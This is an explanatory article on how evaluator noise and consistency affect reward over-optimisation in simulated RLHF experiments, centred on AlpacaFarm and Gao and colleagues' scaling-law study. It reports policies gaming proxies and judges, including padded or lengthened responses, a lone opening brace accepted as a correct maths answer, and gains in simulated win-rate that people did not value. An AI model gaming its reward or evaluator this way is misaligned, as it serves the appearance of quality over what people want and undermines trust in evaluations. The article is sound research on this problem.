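# How evaluator noise and variance affect reward hacking in simulated preference environments

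## How a simulated preference experiment works

Reward hacking happens when an AI system gains reward by exploiting errors in the reward instead of doing what its designers wanted to reward. Chat assistants are prone to it because their reward is based on predictions of what people will prefer. People compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict which one they will pick, and developers then train the assistant to write responses that this model scores highly. Where the predictions are wrong, a poor response can earn a high score, and training pushes the assistant towards more responses like it.

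Preference experiments with real people are slow and expensive. According to the documentation of *AlpacaEval*, a tool that ranks chat models automatically, 1,000 human comparisons cost $300 and take about ten hours, while a judge built on the language model GPT-4 does them for $14 in 24 minutes. Researchers therefore often replace the people with a simulated evaluator, usually a large reward model or a language model prompted to pick the better response. These evaluators' answers tend to vary less than people's. Researchers disagree about whether this lower variance hides reward hacking that would appear with human raters, and much of the disagreement concerns what happens at each step of the experiment.

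### From comparisons to a proxy reward

The model under study, called the policy, is usually a language model that has already learned to follow instructions from example answers. For each prompt, the researchers sample two responses from the policy, and an evaluator picks the better one. The evaluator can be a person, a prompted language model, a program, or a reward model, which is a network that turns a prompt and a response into a single number. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) used prompted language models as evaluators on 10,000 prompts, while *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large reward model to label 100,000 comparisons.

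The researchers then fit another reward model, the proxy, to the recorded choices. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every response a score r and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of 1.1 points gives a response a 75% chance of winning, and a lead of 3 points gives it about a 95% chance. Fitting means adjusting the proxy's weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten points to every response's score doesn't change the probabilities. Gao and colleagues therefore shift each proxy's scores so that the starting policy's average score is zero, which lets them compare proxies.

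The proxy is useful because it can score responses that no evaluator has seen, with very little compute. But its scores for these responses can be unreliable, because the comparisons all come from the starting policy and optimisation can soon produce responses that look little like the ones compared.

### Two ways of optimising the policy

Best-of-n sampling is the simpler method. The researchers draw n responses to a prompt from the starting policy, score them with the proxy and keep the highest-scoring one. The policy's weights don't change, but the selection acts as a new, optimised policy.

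To measure how far an optimised policy π has moved from the starting policy π₀, researchers use the KL divergence: the average, over responses y drawn from π, of log(π(y)/π₀(y)). With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. For best-of-n there is a standard formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

If we replace each response's proxy score with its percentile u among the starting policy's responses, u is uniform between 0 and 1. The highest of n draws then has density n·u^(n−1). The average logarithm of that density over the winning draws is the KL divergence from the starting policy, log n − (n − 1)/n, which doesn't depend on the proxy, the prompt or the model. It is 1.8 nats for best-of-16 and 5.9 for best-of-1024, so drawing 64 times as many samples adds only about 4 nats. A typical response from best-of-16 is about six times as likely under the optimised policy as under the starting one, and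 a typical response from best-of-1024 is about 380 times as likely.

The argument assumes that the n draws all differ. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula is in general only an upper bound. Its simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely responses, whose true divergence cannot exceed log 2, about 0.7 nats, however large n is. The formula is close for long open-ended answers, where the same text almost never comes up twice, but it is loose even at n = 20 for a question like "What is the capital of France?"

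Reinforcement learning changes the policy's weights instead. The policy writes a response, the proxy scores it, an update makes high-scoring responses more probable, and the cycle repeats. A popular algorithm for this is proximal policy optimisation, or PPO. Unchecked, it can carry the policy a very long way from its starting point, so researchers usually subtract a penalty for distance and maximise

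average proxy score − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where β sets the price of each nat. This objective has an exact solution: the ideal policy multiplies the starting probability of each response by exp(r/β) and rescales the results so that they sum to one. With β = 0.5, a response that scores one point higher than another gains a factor of about 7.4 in relative odds. With β near zero, the ideal policy puts nearly all its probability on whatever response the proxy scores highest, whether or not that score is a mistake.

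KL measures optimisation reasonably well within one method but poorly across methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n, both as the policy improves to its best and as it gets worse afterwards.

### Grading the result

The proxy's own score is useless for grading the outcome, because the optimisation raised that score. When the proxy compares a best-of-n response with one fresh draw from the starting policy, each of the n + 1 draws is equally likely to have the highest score. The best-of-n response therefore wins n/(n + 1) of the time, which is 94% at n = 16 and 99.9% at n = 1024. Beirami and colleagues show that this rate is an upper bound once ties are possible. A proxy that assigned scores at random would produce the same figures.

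Every simulation needs a gold evaluator, whose judgement counts as the truth inside the experiment. Researchers can report the average gold score or a win-rate, which is the share of prompts on which the evaluator prefers the policy's response to a fixed reference model's, with ties counting as half. A win-rate of 50% means the policy and the reference model are on par. On the 805 prompts of AlpacaFarm's evaluation set, a win-rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so a two-point dip is weak evidence of a real decline.

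The evaluator that labels the training comparisons can differ from the one that grades the result. An experimenter can add label noise (random errors in the recorded preferences), usually by swapping the preferred and rejected responses at a fixed rate. Swapping labels during grading would only pull win-rates toward 50%. At a 25% swap rate, a true win-rate of 60% would be measured as 55% on average and a true 40% as 45%, so the policies would stay in the same order. Dubois and colleagues therefore leave out the extra noise when they grade. If label noise changes the point at which quality starts to fall, it must do so through its effect on the proxy.

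Plots of the grades against the amount of optimisation typically show the same pattern in this literature. At first the proxy score and gold quality rise together, because most responses that the proxy ranks highly are better. Then gold quality flattens and eventually falls, while the proxy score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues found this pattern for both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. Gold quality can peak early. Dubois and colleagues found that the best n was around 16, although they sampled 1,024 responses by default, and their PPO runs peaked after 40 to 80 of a possible 390 updates.

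Over-optimisation is the part of the gold curve that falls, where pushing the proxy score higher makes the responses worse. A widening gap between the gold and proxy curves is a weaker finding, because gold quality can lag far behind the proxy score and still be improving. More optimisation is then wasteful but harmless.

### Gaming the proxy and gaming the evaluator

The curve measures one kind of failure, in which the policy exploits differences between the proxy and the evaluator whose choices the proxy learned. It does not measure the difference between the evaluator and what people actually want, which Gao and colleagues name as the main limitation of their set-up. Labellers may choose responses that only appear to match their intent, and a simulation that defines its gold evaluator as the truth cannot detect that mistake.

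A policy can exploit either difference. It can drift towards responses that the proxy scores highly but the evaluator would reject, or towards responses that the evaluator wrongly accepts. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, treats exploitation of the evaluator as a separate level of reward hacking. Exploiting the evaluator does not require a learned proxy. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) used the verdicts of language-model judges directly as the reward. Some of their policies ended up answering mathematics problems with strings like a lone opening brace, which the judge marked as correct. They had first planted a few such answers in those policies.

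Consistency plausibly reduces one of these problems and worsens the other. An evaluator that always gives the same answer to the same pair is following a fixed rule, and a proxy can learn that rule more accurately from limited data when random errors don't obscure it. That leaves fewer errors in the proxy to exploit. But if the rule has a flaw, it rewards the flaw every time, so a policy that happens on the flaw is consistently reinforced for exploiting it.

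If an evaluator always picks the longer response, a proxy needs few comparisons to learn that rule. If the same evaluator also serves as the gold standard, the policy's win-rate rises as its responses get longer and never falls. The experimenter would conclude that no reward hacking had occurred, even though the policy produces padding. Much of the dispute about noisy evaluators depends on whether people mean errors in the proxy or errors in the evaluator, because a claim that consistency prevents reward hacking can be right about the proxy but wrong about the evaluator.

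### Variability and systematic error

"Noise" is a loose word for several things that behave differently when an experimenter asks the same question again.

Within-evaluator variability means that one evaluator judges the same pair differently on different occasions. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chat assistants should use what they remember about a user, had ten participants rejudge pairs after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 74% where they had first called one response much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. The sample was small and the task unusual, but other data also suggest that evaluators are inconsistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) looked for cases where one annotator had scored two very similar items at least 15 points apart,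 and found that they were routine among typical annotators rather than confined to a careless few.

Language models are not necessarily more consistent evaluators. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, put each of 29 comparisons to two small OpenAI models 50 times, and on average 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the model's own most common answer. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports lower consistency on a benchmark of chat responses, where its most reliable judge gave the same judgement on all three runs only 61.3% of the time. Experimenters can partly control how consistent a simulated evaluator is. Always taking the model's most likely output reduces the variation, though Yagubyan found that some remains. Storing each verdict and reusing it, as AlpacaEval does, makes repeated answers identical.

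Between-evaluator variability means that different evaluators judge the same pair differently. Yagubyan's two judges agreed on 76% of the comparisons. Among human evaluators, some of this variability is not error, because one reader may want a brief answer and another a detailed one, and both report their preference correctly.

A systematic error recurs whenever a response has a certain feature, so repeated judgements do not average it out. One of Yagubyan's judges, GPT-4o-mini, tended to favour the response shown first, which won the majority of trials on 21 of the 29 questions. For the other judge, the first response won the majority on 17, which could be due to chance. Repeating a comparison in the same order would reproduce the error. Shuffling the order turns it into something closer to random variation, which is why careful experimenters do it. Shuffling does not remove a preference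 for length, because a response is just as long in either position.

### Evaluator variance and evaluator bias

Two statistics measure an evaluator's inconsistency and error separately. Evaluator variance is the rate at which a single judgement disagrees with the majority of other judgements from the same source. Evaluator bias is the rate at which a source's majority judgement disagrees with the human majority. These definitions differ from the standard statistical definitions of variance and bias.

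*AlpacaEval* computes them from about 650 prompts with four human judgements each. For variance, the procedure sets aside one of the four judgements, takes the majority of the remaining three, checks whether the two match, and averages over all the ways of choosing the one to set aside. For bias, it compares the majority of four judgements by the evaluator with the majority of the four human judgements, breaking ties at random. The documentation gives these results, in percent:

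| Evaluator | Variance | Bias | Single judgement matches human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 34.3 | 0 (by definition) | 65.7 |
| GPT-4 judge | 14.6 | 28.4 | 69.2 |
| ChatGPT judge | 34.1 | 39.4 | 57.3 |
| "Always pick the longer response" | 0 | 37.8 | 62.2 |

The ChatGPT judge has almost the same variance as the crowdworkers but the highest bias in the table, so a judge can be as inconsistent as humans without matching their judgement. The length rule is perfectly consistent, yet its choice differs from the human majority's on more than a third of prompts. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) found a milder version of this pattern in two small judge models. The model that more often repeated its own scores exactly (97.3% of the time, against 92.3%) tracked human ratings less well.

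A worked example shows how label flips translate into evaluator variance. Suppose an evaluator is deterministic, and the experimenter then flips each of its labels independently with a probability of 25%. The majority of three draws is wrong when at least two of them are flipped, which has a probability of 3 × 0.25² × 0.75 + 0.25³, or 15.6%. A fourth draw disagrees with that majority when exactly one of the two is wrong:

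0.25 × 0.844 + 0.75 × 0.156 = 0.328

The variance is about 33%, which is higher than the flip rate because the majority it is measured against is sometimes wrong too. At a flip rate of 17.5%, the majority is wrong 8.1% of the time and the variance is about 23%.

Errors in the crowdworkers' majority vote also inflate the bias figures. If each crowdworker missed the right answer at random 25% of the time, the majority of four, with ties broken by coin toss, would be wrong on 15.6% of pairs. An evaluator that was always right would then show a bias of about 16%. AlpacaEval's documentation warns that its bias figures are probably overestimates for this reason.

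Evaluator variance is also an average over pairs, so very different evaluators can have the same variance. An evaluator that chooses at random on two-thirds of pairs and is perfectly consistent on the rest has a variance of 33%, the same as one whose labels are flipped with 25% probability on every pair. Real judges can be closer to the first kind. For Yagubyan's two models, the mean rate of minority verdicts was 13% to 14%, but the rate was only 4% to 6% on the median question and around half on the worst questions.

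## The view that simulators must reproduce human variability

Some researchers think simulated evaluators give misleading results because their labels vary too little. Human labels contain many errors, so a proxy trained on them has flaws that a policy can exploit. Cleaner simulated labels produce a more accurate proxy, so over-optimisation appears later or not at all. The experimenter then greatly overestimates how much a policy can be optimised with human feedback before over-optimisation begins.

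Most of the evidence for this view comes from AlpacaFarm, the simulator that Dubois and colleagues released in May 2023. They wanted researchers to compare training methods cheaply in simulation and then rerun the best one with human raters. A simulator for that purpose has to rank the methods correctly and show roughly when each one stops helping, but it doesn't have to produce good models. If quality never fell in the simulator, the method that used the most computing power would tend to look best.

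### How AlpacaFarm imitates a crowd

AlpacaFarm's simulated crowd has 13 annotators, each a language model with its own prompt. Five use GPT-4, four use ChatGPT and four use Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. The prompts differ in their format, their worked examples and how many pairs the model judges at once. One GPT-4 prompt asks the model to prefer longer responses, and another asks it to prefer shorter ones. All 13 annotators run at temperature 1, which makes the model sample its output at random instead of always taking the likeliest continuation, so even a single annotator can change its answer. Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of underlying model; two GPT-4 annotators, for example, tend to agree with each other more than either does with a ChatGPT annotator.

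The researchers then add label noise to imitate people who contradict themselves. On half of the pairs, they replace the pool's verdict with a fair coin toss. The coin disagrees with the pool half the time, so a quarter of all labels are reversed. This also halves the cost, from $12 to $6 per 1,000 comparisons, because the coin tosses don't require a language model.

Dubois and colleagues flip labels only in the training data. They argue that this doesn't make the simulated crowd less faithful to human judgement, because the flips favour no type of response and so leave the underlying preferences unchanged.

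The comparison simulator was a single GPT-4 prompt from the pool, run at temperature 0, which makes its answers nearly deterministic. Agreement with people gives little reason to prefer the pool. Without flips, the pool matched the majority of three human judgements on 65% of pairs, compared with 66% for a further human and 68% for the best single GPT-4 prompt. The pool's preferences also resembled people's in some respects. People preferred the longer response 62% of the time and the pool 64%. For responses containing lists, the figures were 69% and 63%. The case for the noisy pool therefore depends on the results of training on its labels.

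### Three sources of labels

In the main experiment, Dubois and colleagues used LLaMA 7B, a small language model from Meta, as the policy and first fine-tuned it on 10,000 example answers. They collected preferences between pairs of its responses to another 10,000 prompts, and trained separate proxies on labels from human crowdworkers, the noisy pool and the single GPT-4 prompt. They then optimised against each proxy using best-of-n, PPO and expert iteration, which fine-tunes the policy on the winners of best-of-n. They measured quality by win-rate against responses from Davinci003.

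With human labels, win-rates rose and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. Win-rates also rose and then fell with labels from the noisy pool. Expert iteration was an exception in both cases, with win-rates levelling off without a clear decline. With the GPT-4 labels, win-rates kept rising for as long as the researchers increased the optimisation.

The GPT-4 arm also ranked the methods in the wrong order, with best-of-1024 far ahead of PPO. Human judges gave PPO trained on human labels a win-rate of 55.1% and best-of-1024 only 50.7%. A researcher who relied on the GPT-4 arm would have picked the weaker method, which also requires generating 1,024 samples per prompt.

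The size of the human decline is harder to establish, at least for best-of-n. Dubois and colleagues report a human win-rate of 51% for best-of-16 and 50.7% for best-of-1024. If both figures are right, drawing 64 times as many samples did no measurable harm. One of them may be mislabeled, because the list of average response lengths includes human-trained best-of-n only up to n = 128. Each human win-rate also has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so two win-rates, if treated as independent, have to differ by almost five points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

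The PPO runs were not fully comparable either, because Dubois and colleagues chose a KL penalty of 0.02 for human labels and 0.002 for simulated ones. They explain that the proxies' scores are on different scales, so the same penalty would restrain one policy more than another. In their plots, the average proxy score reaches about 3.5 in the GPT-4 arm and about 0.5 in the noisy-pool arm. Best-of-n offers a cleaner comparison because it has no penalty to tune.

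To explain the difference between the arms, Dubois and colleagues measured the evaluator variance of each source:

| Source of the training labels | Evaluator variance | Does quality fall under heavy optimisation? |
|---|---|---|
| Single GPT-4 prompt | 10% | No |
| Pool without flips | 26% | No |
| Human crowdworkers | 35% | Yes |
| Pool with 25% flips | 43% | Yes |

These figures suggest that labels become noisy enough to cause over-optimisation above a threshold of around 30%. The researchers hypothesise that inconsistent labels degrade the proxy, and write only that variability is "partly" responsible for what happened with human raters. In slides for a later talk, Dubois and colleagues stated without this hedge that noisy human feedback leads to over-optimisation. The table alone can't support that stronger claim, because it has only four rows and the sources in it differ in their tastes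 as well as in their consistency.

### Which ingredient produces the decline

To narrow down the cause, Dubois and colleagues ran a further experiment using best-of-n, comparing the pool and the single GPT-4 prompt, each with and without flips. Without flips, win-rates kept rising for both. With flips, the pool showed the strongest over-optimisation, and the GPT-4 prompt appeared to show some too. The researchers conclude that the flips account for most of the effect.

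The comparison between the two versions of the pool is the best evidence for this view. Both versions use the same 13 annotators for preferences and the same noise-free pool to define quality. The only difference is that one adds random errors to the training labels, and its curve rises and then falls instead of rising steadily. That is hard to explain unless the noise is part of the cause.

But the result is narrower than the claim that simulators need human variability. The decline came from randomly flipped labels, not from the thirteen annotators' disagreements with one another and sometimes with themselves. A researcher who built a varied panel of judges without the random flips would have followed much of AlpacaFarm's advice about imitating a crowd and still have seen no over-optimisation.

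The researchers also tested flip rates of 0, 17.5, 25 and 35%. The effect grew roughly in line with the rate, and 25% was the lowest at which over-optimisation appeared. They say they chose 25% for that reason, so they adjusted the simulator until it showed the behaviour they wanted to reproduce. The match between the noisy pool and the human raters therefore shows that random flips can produce a curve like the human one, but it isn't independent evidence that human inconsistency produced the human curve.

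The flip rates also cause trouble for the idea of a variance threshold. Suppose that each judgement from the clean pool departs from the pool's usual verdict 20% of the time, independently. The formula for evaluator variance then gives 26%, which is what the researchers measured. Adding 25% flips raises the error rate to

0.20 × 0.75 + 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.35

and the variance to 43%, again as measured. So this simple model fits the pool well. At a flip rate of 17.5%, the error rate is

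0.20 × 0.825 + 0.80 × 0.175 = 0.305

and the variance comes out at 39%.

That variance already exceeds the human figure of 35%, yet a flip rate of 17.5% did not induce over-optimisation. If the researchers varied the flip rate on the pool, which seems likely since they were choosing the pool's setting, then over-optimisation required more than human-level variance. If they used the single GPT-4 prompt, the same reasoning gives a variance of about 30% at the 17.5% rate, which is still consistent with a threshold at the human level.

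On the first reading, human labels do more damage than random flips at the same variance. People's errors may be less random than coin tosses, and *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* reports systematic inconsistencies in existing datasets of human ratings. The noisy pool would then have the wrong kind of error, offset by having more of it.

The GPT-4 prompt with 25% flips is a fairer test of human-like variance than the noisy pool, because by the same arithmetic its variance is about 38%, reasonably close to the crowdworkers' 35%. Dubois and colleagues are more tentative about this result, writing that over-optimisation "also seems present".

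### Choosing methods and training models

The main argument for AlpacaFarm's usefulness is that it ranks methods much as people do. Dubois and colleagues trained and graded methods in the simulator, repeated the exercise with human labels and human judges, and found a rank correlation of 0.98, where 1 would mean an identical order. The two rankings differed in two places. Human judges preferred the starting policy, fine-tuned on 10,000 examples, to a version fine-tuned on 52,000, and the simulator ranked them the other way round. Human judges also ranked PPO above ChatGPT, while the simulator ranked it below. The researchers don't consider either difference a serious mistake, because they had not expected the two fine-tuned models to differ much, or a model as small as LLaMA 7B to beat ChatGPT by a large margin.

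A correlation this high is easier to achieve than it sounds, because the comparison includes models that almost any sensible evaluator would put at opposite ends: GPT-4, with a human win-rate of 69.8%, and the original LLaMA 7B, with 6.5%. Leaving out the models that the team did not train lowers the correlation to 0.94, which is equivalent to swapping one adjacent pair in the ranking of the remaining six methods.

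The correlation also doesn't show whether the noise was necessary, because Dubois and colleagues calculated it for the noisy simulator and give no equivalent figure for training on consistent labels. For consistent labels, they have only the GPT-4 arm's ordering of one pair of methods, best-of-1024 and PPO, and the true order of that pair is a little uncertain. PPO led by 4.4 points with human judges, which is less than two standard errors, and by only 1.8 points in the noisy simulator. Still, PPO led in both, whereas best-of-1024 led by a wide margin in the GPT-4 arm.

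Noisy labels have a cost when the aim is to train a model for people to use. The researchers asked human judges to grade policies trained with PPO on each source of labels:

| Policy | Human win-rate |
|---|---|
| Starting policy | 44% |
| PPO on noisy-pool labels | 43% |
| PPO on single GPT-4 labels | 50% |
| PPO on human labels | 55% |

Dubois and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between faithfulness and performance. A simulator that reproduces over-optimisation trains worse models, so they recommend the noisy pool for comparing methods and a single consistent annotator for training a model that will go straight to users. In a Stanford CRFM announcement, they add that moving a model directly from simulated labels to human users "can be brittle", and that retraining on human preferences still works better.

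Inside the simulator, PPO on the noisy pool's labels raised the win-rate from 36.7% to 46.8%, but human judges saw no improvement. The policy had learned to raise its simulated win-rate in ways that people didn't value. This was a failure of the evaluator that could not be detected from the simulator's own grades, and adding human-like noise did not prevent it. Noise can't be the whole reason the simulated labels transferred badly, because the human labels were also noisy and produced the best model of the four. The researchers estimated that the noisy pool's majority verdict differed from the human majority on 35% of pairs, though some of that difference reflects errors in the human vote.

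### Each arm grades its own work

In the main experiment, human raters graded the policies trained on human labels, the noise-free pool graded those trained on noisy-pool labels, and the single GPT-4 prompt graded those trained on its own labels. This setup hides any flaw that the labeller and the judge share, as it did with the evaluator that always picks the longer response. For example, if the GPT-4 prompt overrates confident, detailed answers, its curve could keep rising long after people had begun to dislike the responses.

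This matters most for the arm that showed no decline. For policies trained on GPT-4 labels, people graded only one PPO checkpoint, taken after 30 updates, whereas PPO in the other arms typically peaked after 40 to 80. To find out whether the GPT-4 arm escaped over-optimisation, people would have to grade its best-of-1024 responses and its later PPO checkpoints. Without those grades, we can conclude only that the policy did not over-optimise by the standards of the GPT-4 prompt.

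*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a later experiment that trained a model on programming problems, using a small judging model's verdicts as the reward. The judge's reward rose, but running unit tests as an independent check showed that performance declined. The experiment had only one run per judge, and the reward and test results come from different sets of problems, so this is more an illustration than a measurement.

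This objection weakens the claim that GPT-4's consistency prevented reward hacking, but not the evidence that random flips made it worse. The same judge evaluated the pool with flips and the pool without, so the objection doesn't affect that comparison. A shared judge also doesn't rule out a decline, because the proxy can still make errors that the judge doesn't. In the human arm, humans provided both the training preferences and the evaluations, and win-rates still fell.

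The policies in the two arms that did decline may have gone wrong in different ways, although Dubois and colleagues treat the similar shape of the curves as a sign that the simulator captures what happens with people. With human labels, the average response from PPO shrank from 683 characters after 40 updates to 624 after 80 and 496 after 200. With noisy-pool labels, it grew from 638 characters after 20 updates to 863 after 80, when it was 38% longer than the average response with human labels. Different KL penalties may explain part of this gap. Even so, the simulator might give researchers a reasonable answer about when quality falls but could mislead them about which bad habits a policy picks up.

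Writing for Stanford CRFM, the researchers acknowledge that they don't know how much of the improvement in even the rising part of the human curve came from better content and how much from exploiting raters' taste in style. The human-trained policy wrote longer answers, and the raters liked longer answers.

### Whose variability?

The 35% target comes from one small group. Dubois and colleagues tested 34 Amazon Mechanical Turk crowdworkers on 25 questions and kept the 16 who agreed with the research team more than 70% of the time. They later removed a worker whose answers matched GPT-4's only about half the time, the rate expected from guessing. Both steps probably made the group more consistent than an unscreened crowd, and the second also brought it closer to GPT-4.

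The measured variance also depends on how the researchers recorded preferences. Raters could call a response better or only slightly better, and the researchers counted both equally. About 18% of the collected preferences were slight. If the researchers had allowed ties or dropped the slight preferences, the measured variance would probably have been lower, even with the same raters holding the same opinions.

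Human raters can be far more consistent than this. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, nine people rated 300 model responses, and the average correlation between two raters' scores was 0.967. A correlation between scores isn't directly comparable to a rate of disagreement over pairs, but raters like these clearly don't answer at random half the time. Simulating them with AlpacaFarm's 25% flips would add noise that the real raters don't have.

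Stanford CRFM's announcement says that the human results are specific to the evaluation data and the pool of annotators. The same caution should apply to the flip rate. Anyone who wants human-like noise in a simulator should first measure how much the relevant people disagree on the task. If they are more consistent, the simulator would need fewer flips or a smaller pool of prompts.

A more direct test of the theory would use no simulator. Researchers could collect several human votes on each pair, train one proxy on single votes and another on majority votes, and have new human raters grade the resulting policies. If random inconsistency drives over-optimisation, the majority-vote policy should peak later. AlpacaFarm collected four judgements per pair on a small sample to estimate variance, but it trained its human-data proxy on ordinary noisy labels, so it has no low-noise human condition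 for comparison.

### A result from 2023

Dubois and colleagues fine-tuned only LLaMA 7B and built the proxies from the same fine-tuned starting point. The prompts were fairly simple, single-turn requests, and all the simulated judges were OpenAI models. The researchers list the single base model, the simple prompts and the small group of raters among their limitations. They don't expect these to affect the simulator's usefulness much, but they advise users to be vigilant and hope for validation on other models and datasets.

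The amount of data may matter as much as the model. A flip rate that causes over-optimisation in a small experiment might be harmless in a larger one, because a proxy trained on many more comparisons has a better chance of averaging out random flips. AlpacaFarm's proxies learned from 10,000 pairs. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used 300,000 labels and reports the same scaling trend with and without noise, even though 33.6% of the labels differed from their noiseless versions.

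Nobody can now rerun the experiment with the original pool of 13 annotators, because four of them used Davinci003, which OpenAI withdrew in January 2024, according to its *GPT-4 API general availability*. A replication would need a new pool, and apparently nobody has published a repeat of the three-arm experiment with judges from 2025 or 2026. We therefore don't know whether a current judge with a single prompt would produce the same unbroken rise as GPT-4 did in 2023.

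*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), the nearest later experiment, suggests that the proxy's accuracy affects over-optimisation. It used a gold reward model to relabel 20,000 AlpacaFarm comparisons, then trained a small proxy, TinyLlama, on them. PPO over-optimised against this proxy earlier than in the same team's experiments on a larger dataset. The paper attributes this to the small dataset, which left the proxy less accurate. That fits AlpacaFarm's proposed mechanism, but it also suggests that noisy labels are only one of several ways to get a proxy that a policy can exploit. The experiment compared training algorithms and had no human arm, so it can't settle whether a simulator needs noise.

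Researchers have nevertheless gone on building inconsistency into their simulated evaluators, often in more elaborate forms than a coin toss:

- *DxHF* (2025), a study of tools for human annotators, first has a language model score both responses and then chooses between them at random, with an adjustable setting for how reliably the better one wins.
- *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) uses three synthetic annotators. One is stable, one consistently gives moderate rewards to deceptive traps, and one rewards those traps erratically.
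- *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) applies five kinds of error at once, including outright mistakes, skipped questions and a tendency to judge a sequence of behaviour mostly by how it ends.

These designs assume that a realistic evaluator should be inconsistent, but they model the inconsistency differently. In AlpacaFarm, every pair has the same chance of a flipped label, however obvious the right answer is. In *DxHF*, mistakes are more likely when the two scores are close. In the reward-discounting study, the erratic annotator is inconsistent about the specific behaviour that the policy should avoid.

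## The view that a perfectly consistent evaluator is enough

Other researchers see no need to build inconsistency into a simulated evaluator, because the quality of a policy's outputs can peak and then fall even when the labels contain no random errors. The proxy reward model has limited parameters and learns from a limited number of comparisons, so it will still have errors that the policy can exploit.

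### A decline without label noise

The main evidence comes from Gao and colleagues, whose gold evaluator was a 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI built for its InstructGPT assistants. For each pair of responses, they marked the one with the higher gold score as preferred, however small the difference. They set aside 10,000 of the 100,000 comparisons for testing and trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. The same gold evaluator then scored the optimised policies.

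This labelling is deterministic, yet the gold score rose and then fell as the researchers optimised against the proxy. They saw similar-looking curves in a second setting, WebGPT, where a model answers questions using web pages.

One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, the highest-scoring of ten responses was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. At n = 100, the top response was about a tornado full of sharp debris. Its proxy score was 0.90, compared with 0.23 for the sponge, but its gold score was −0.34. At n = 30,000, the top response was a pothole, and the gold score recovered to 0.55. Results for single prompts are erratic, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in the average over many prompts.

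Gao and colleagues also tried sampled labels, where chance decides the preferred response. In a footnote, they report only that the results were noisier. They don't say whether gold quality peaked earlier or fell further, so we can't tell from their report whether noise makes over-optimisation worse.

### The two fitted curves

Gao and colleagues found that simple formulas describe the average gold score well. They measure distance from the starting policy by d, the square root of the KL divergence:

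best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

The starting policy scores zero, and one unit is one standard deviation of the gold scores. The coefficient α describes how quickly optimisation raises the gold score at first, and β describes how quickly the gains shrink with distance. Both depend on the proxy, and the researchers fit them separately for each method.

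For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so the peak lies at d = α/(2β) and its height is α²/(4β). Take α = 1 and β = 0.25 as an illustration. The peak is then at d = 2, or 4 nats, which corresponds to n of about 147:

| n | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,024 | 2.44 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The curve is very flat near its peak. Drawing seven times as many samples as the best n reduces the gain by only 5%, so an experiment that stops at n = 1,024 could easily miss the decline.

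Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data only up to n = 1,000. They then ran an experiment up to n = 60,000, and the formula predicted the results well. This is better evidence for the formula than a good fit to data they already had.

For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1). With the same illustrative coefficients, d would be about 20 at the peak, which is a KL divergence of about 400 nats. This example shows how slowly a logarithmic penalty takes effect, but it isn't a forecast, because real coefficients differ between the two methods. The formula probably fails very close to the starting policy, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

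Policy size mattered less than the researchers expected. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started from a higher level, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same. This suggests the proxy's errors largely determine where the peak falls.

### Where the errors come from

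Some of the proxy's errors come from having too few comparisons. A label records only which of two responses won, so many scoring rules can fit every label and still score new responses differently. Below about 2,000 comparisons, Gao and colleagues' proxies did little better than guessing, whatever their size. Training four times on the same comparisons didn't improve the gold score, whereas training once on four times as many improved it substantially.

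Above that threshold, more data raised gold scores and reduced over-optimisation. Larger proxies generally improved faster, but they didn't cross the threshold much earlier. The researchers caution that this last result contradicts some of their other internal findings and may be specific to the set-up. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* gives a theoretical reason to expect such a limit. It derives a ceiling on the gain from a given number of comparisons, which applies even if every label is correct.

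A proxy can also be too small to represent the gold evaluator's rule. Suppose the gold evaluator penalises factual mistakes, but a tiny proxy can't recognise them. The proxy might instead reward precise dates and names, because accurate answers in its training data tended to contain them. A policy could then raise its score by inventing dates. More labels would help only until the proxy had learned the best rule it can represent.

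Gao and colleagues tested the effect of size by training proxies of different sizes on the same 90,000 comparisons. As the proxies grew, β fell smoothly for both methods, roughly in line with the logarithm of the parameter count. For reinforcement learning, α hardly changed, so nearly all the benefit of a larger proxy came from the lower β, which makes the peak later and higher.

The remaining errors occur on responses unlike the training data. If longer answers are better throughout the training comparisons, a proxy may learn to score longer answers higher at any length. Optimisation then produces answers longer than any in the comparisons, past the point where extra length helps. Gao and colleagues expect this kind of failure to be the main reason gold scores fall. If the proxy's score were just the gold score plus well-behaved independent noise, selecting for high proxy scores would raise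 the gold score more slowly but never lower it.

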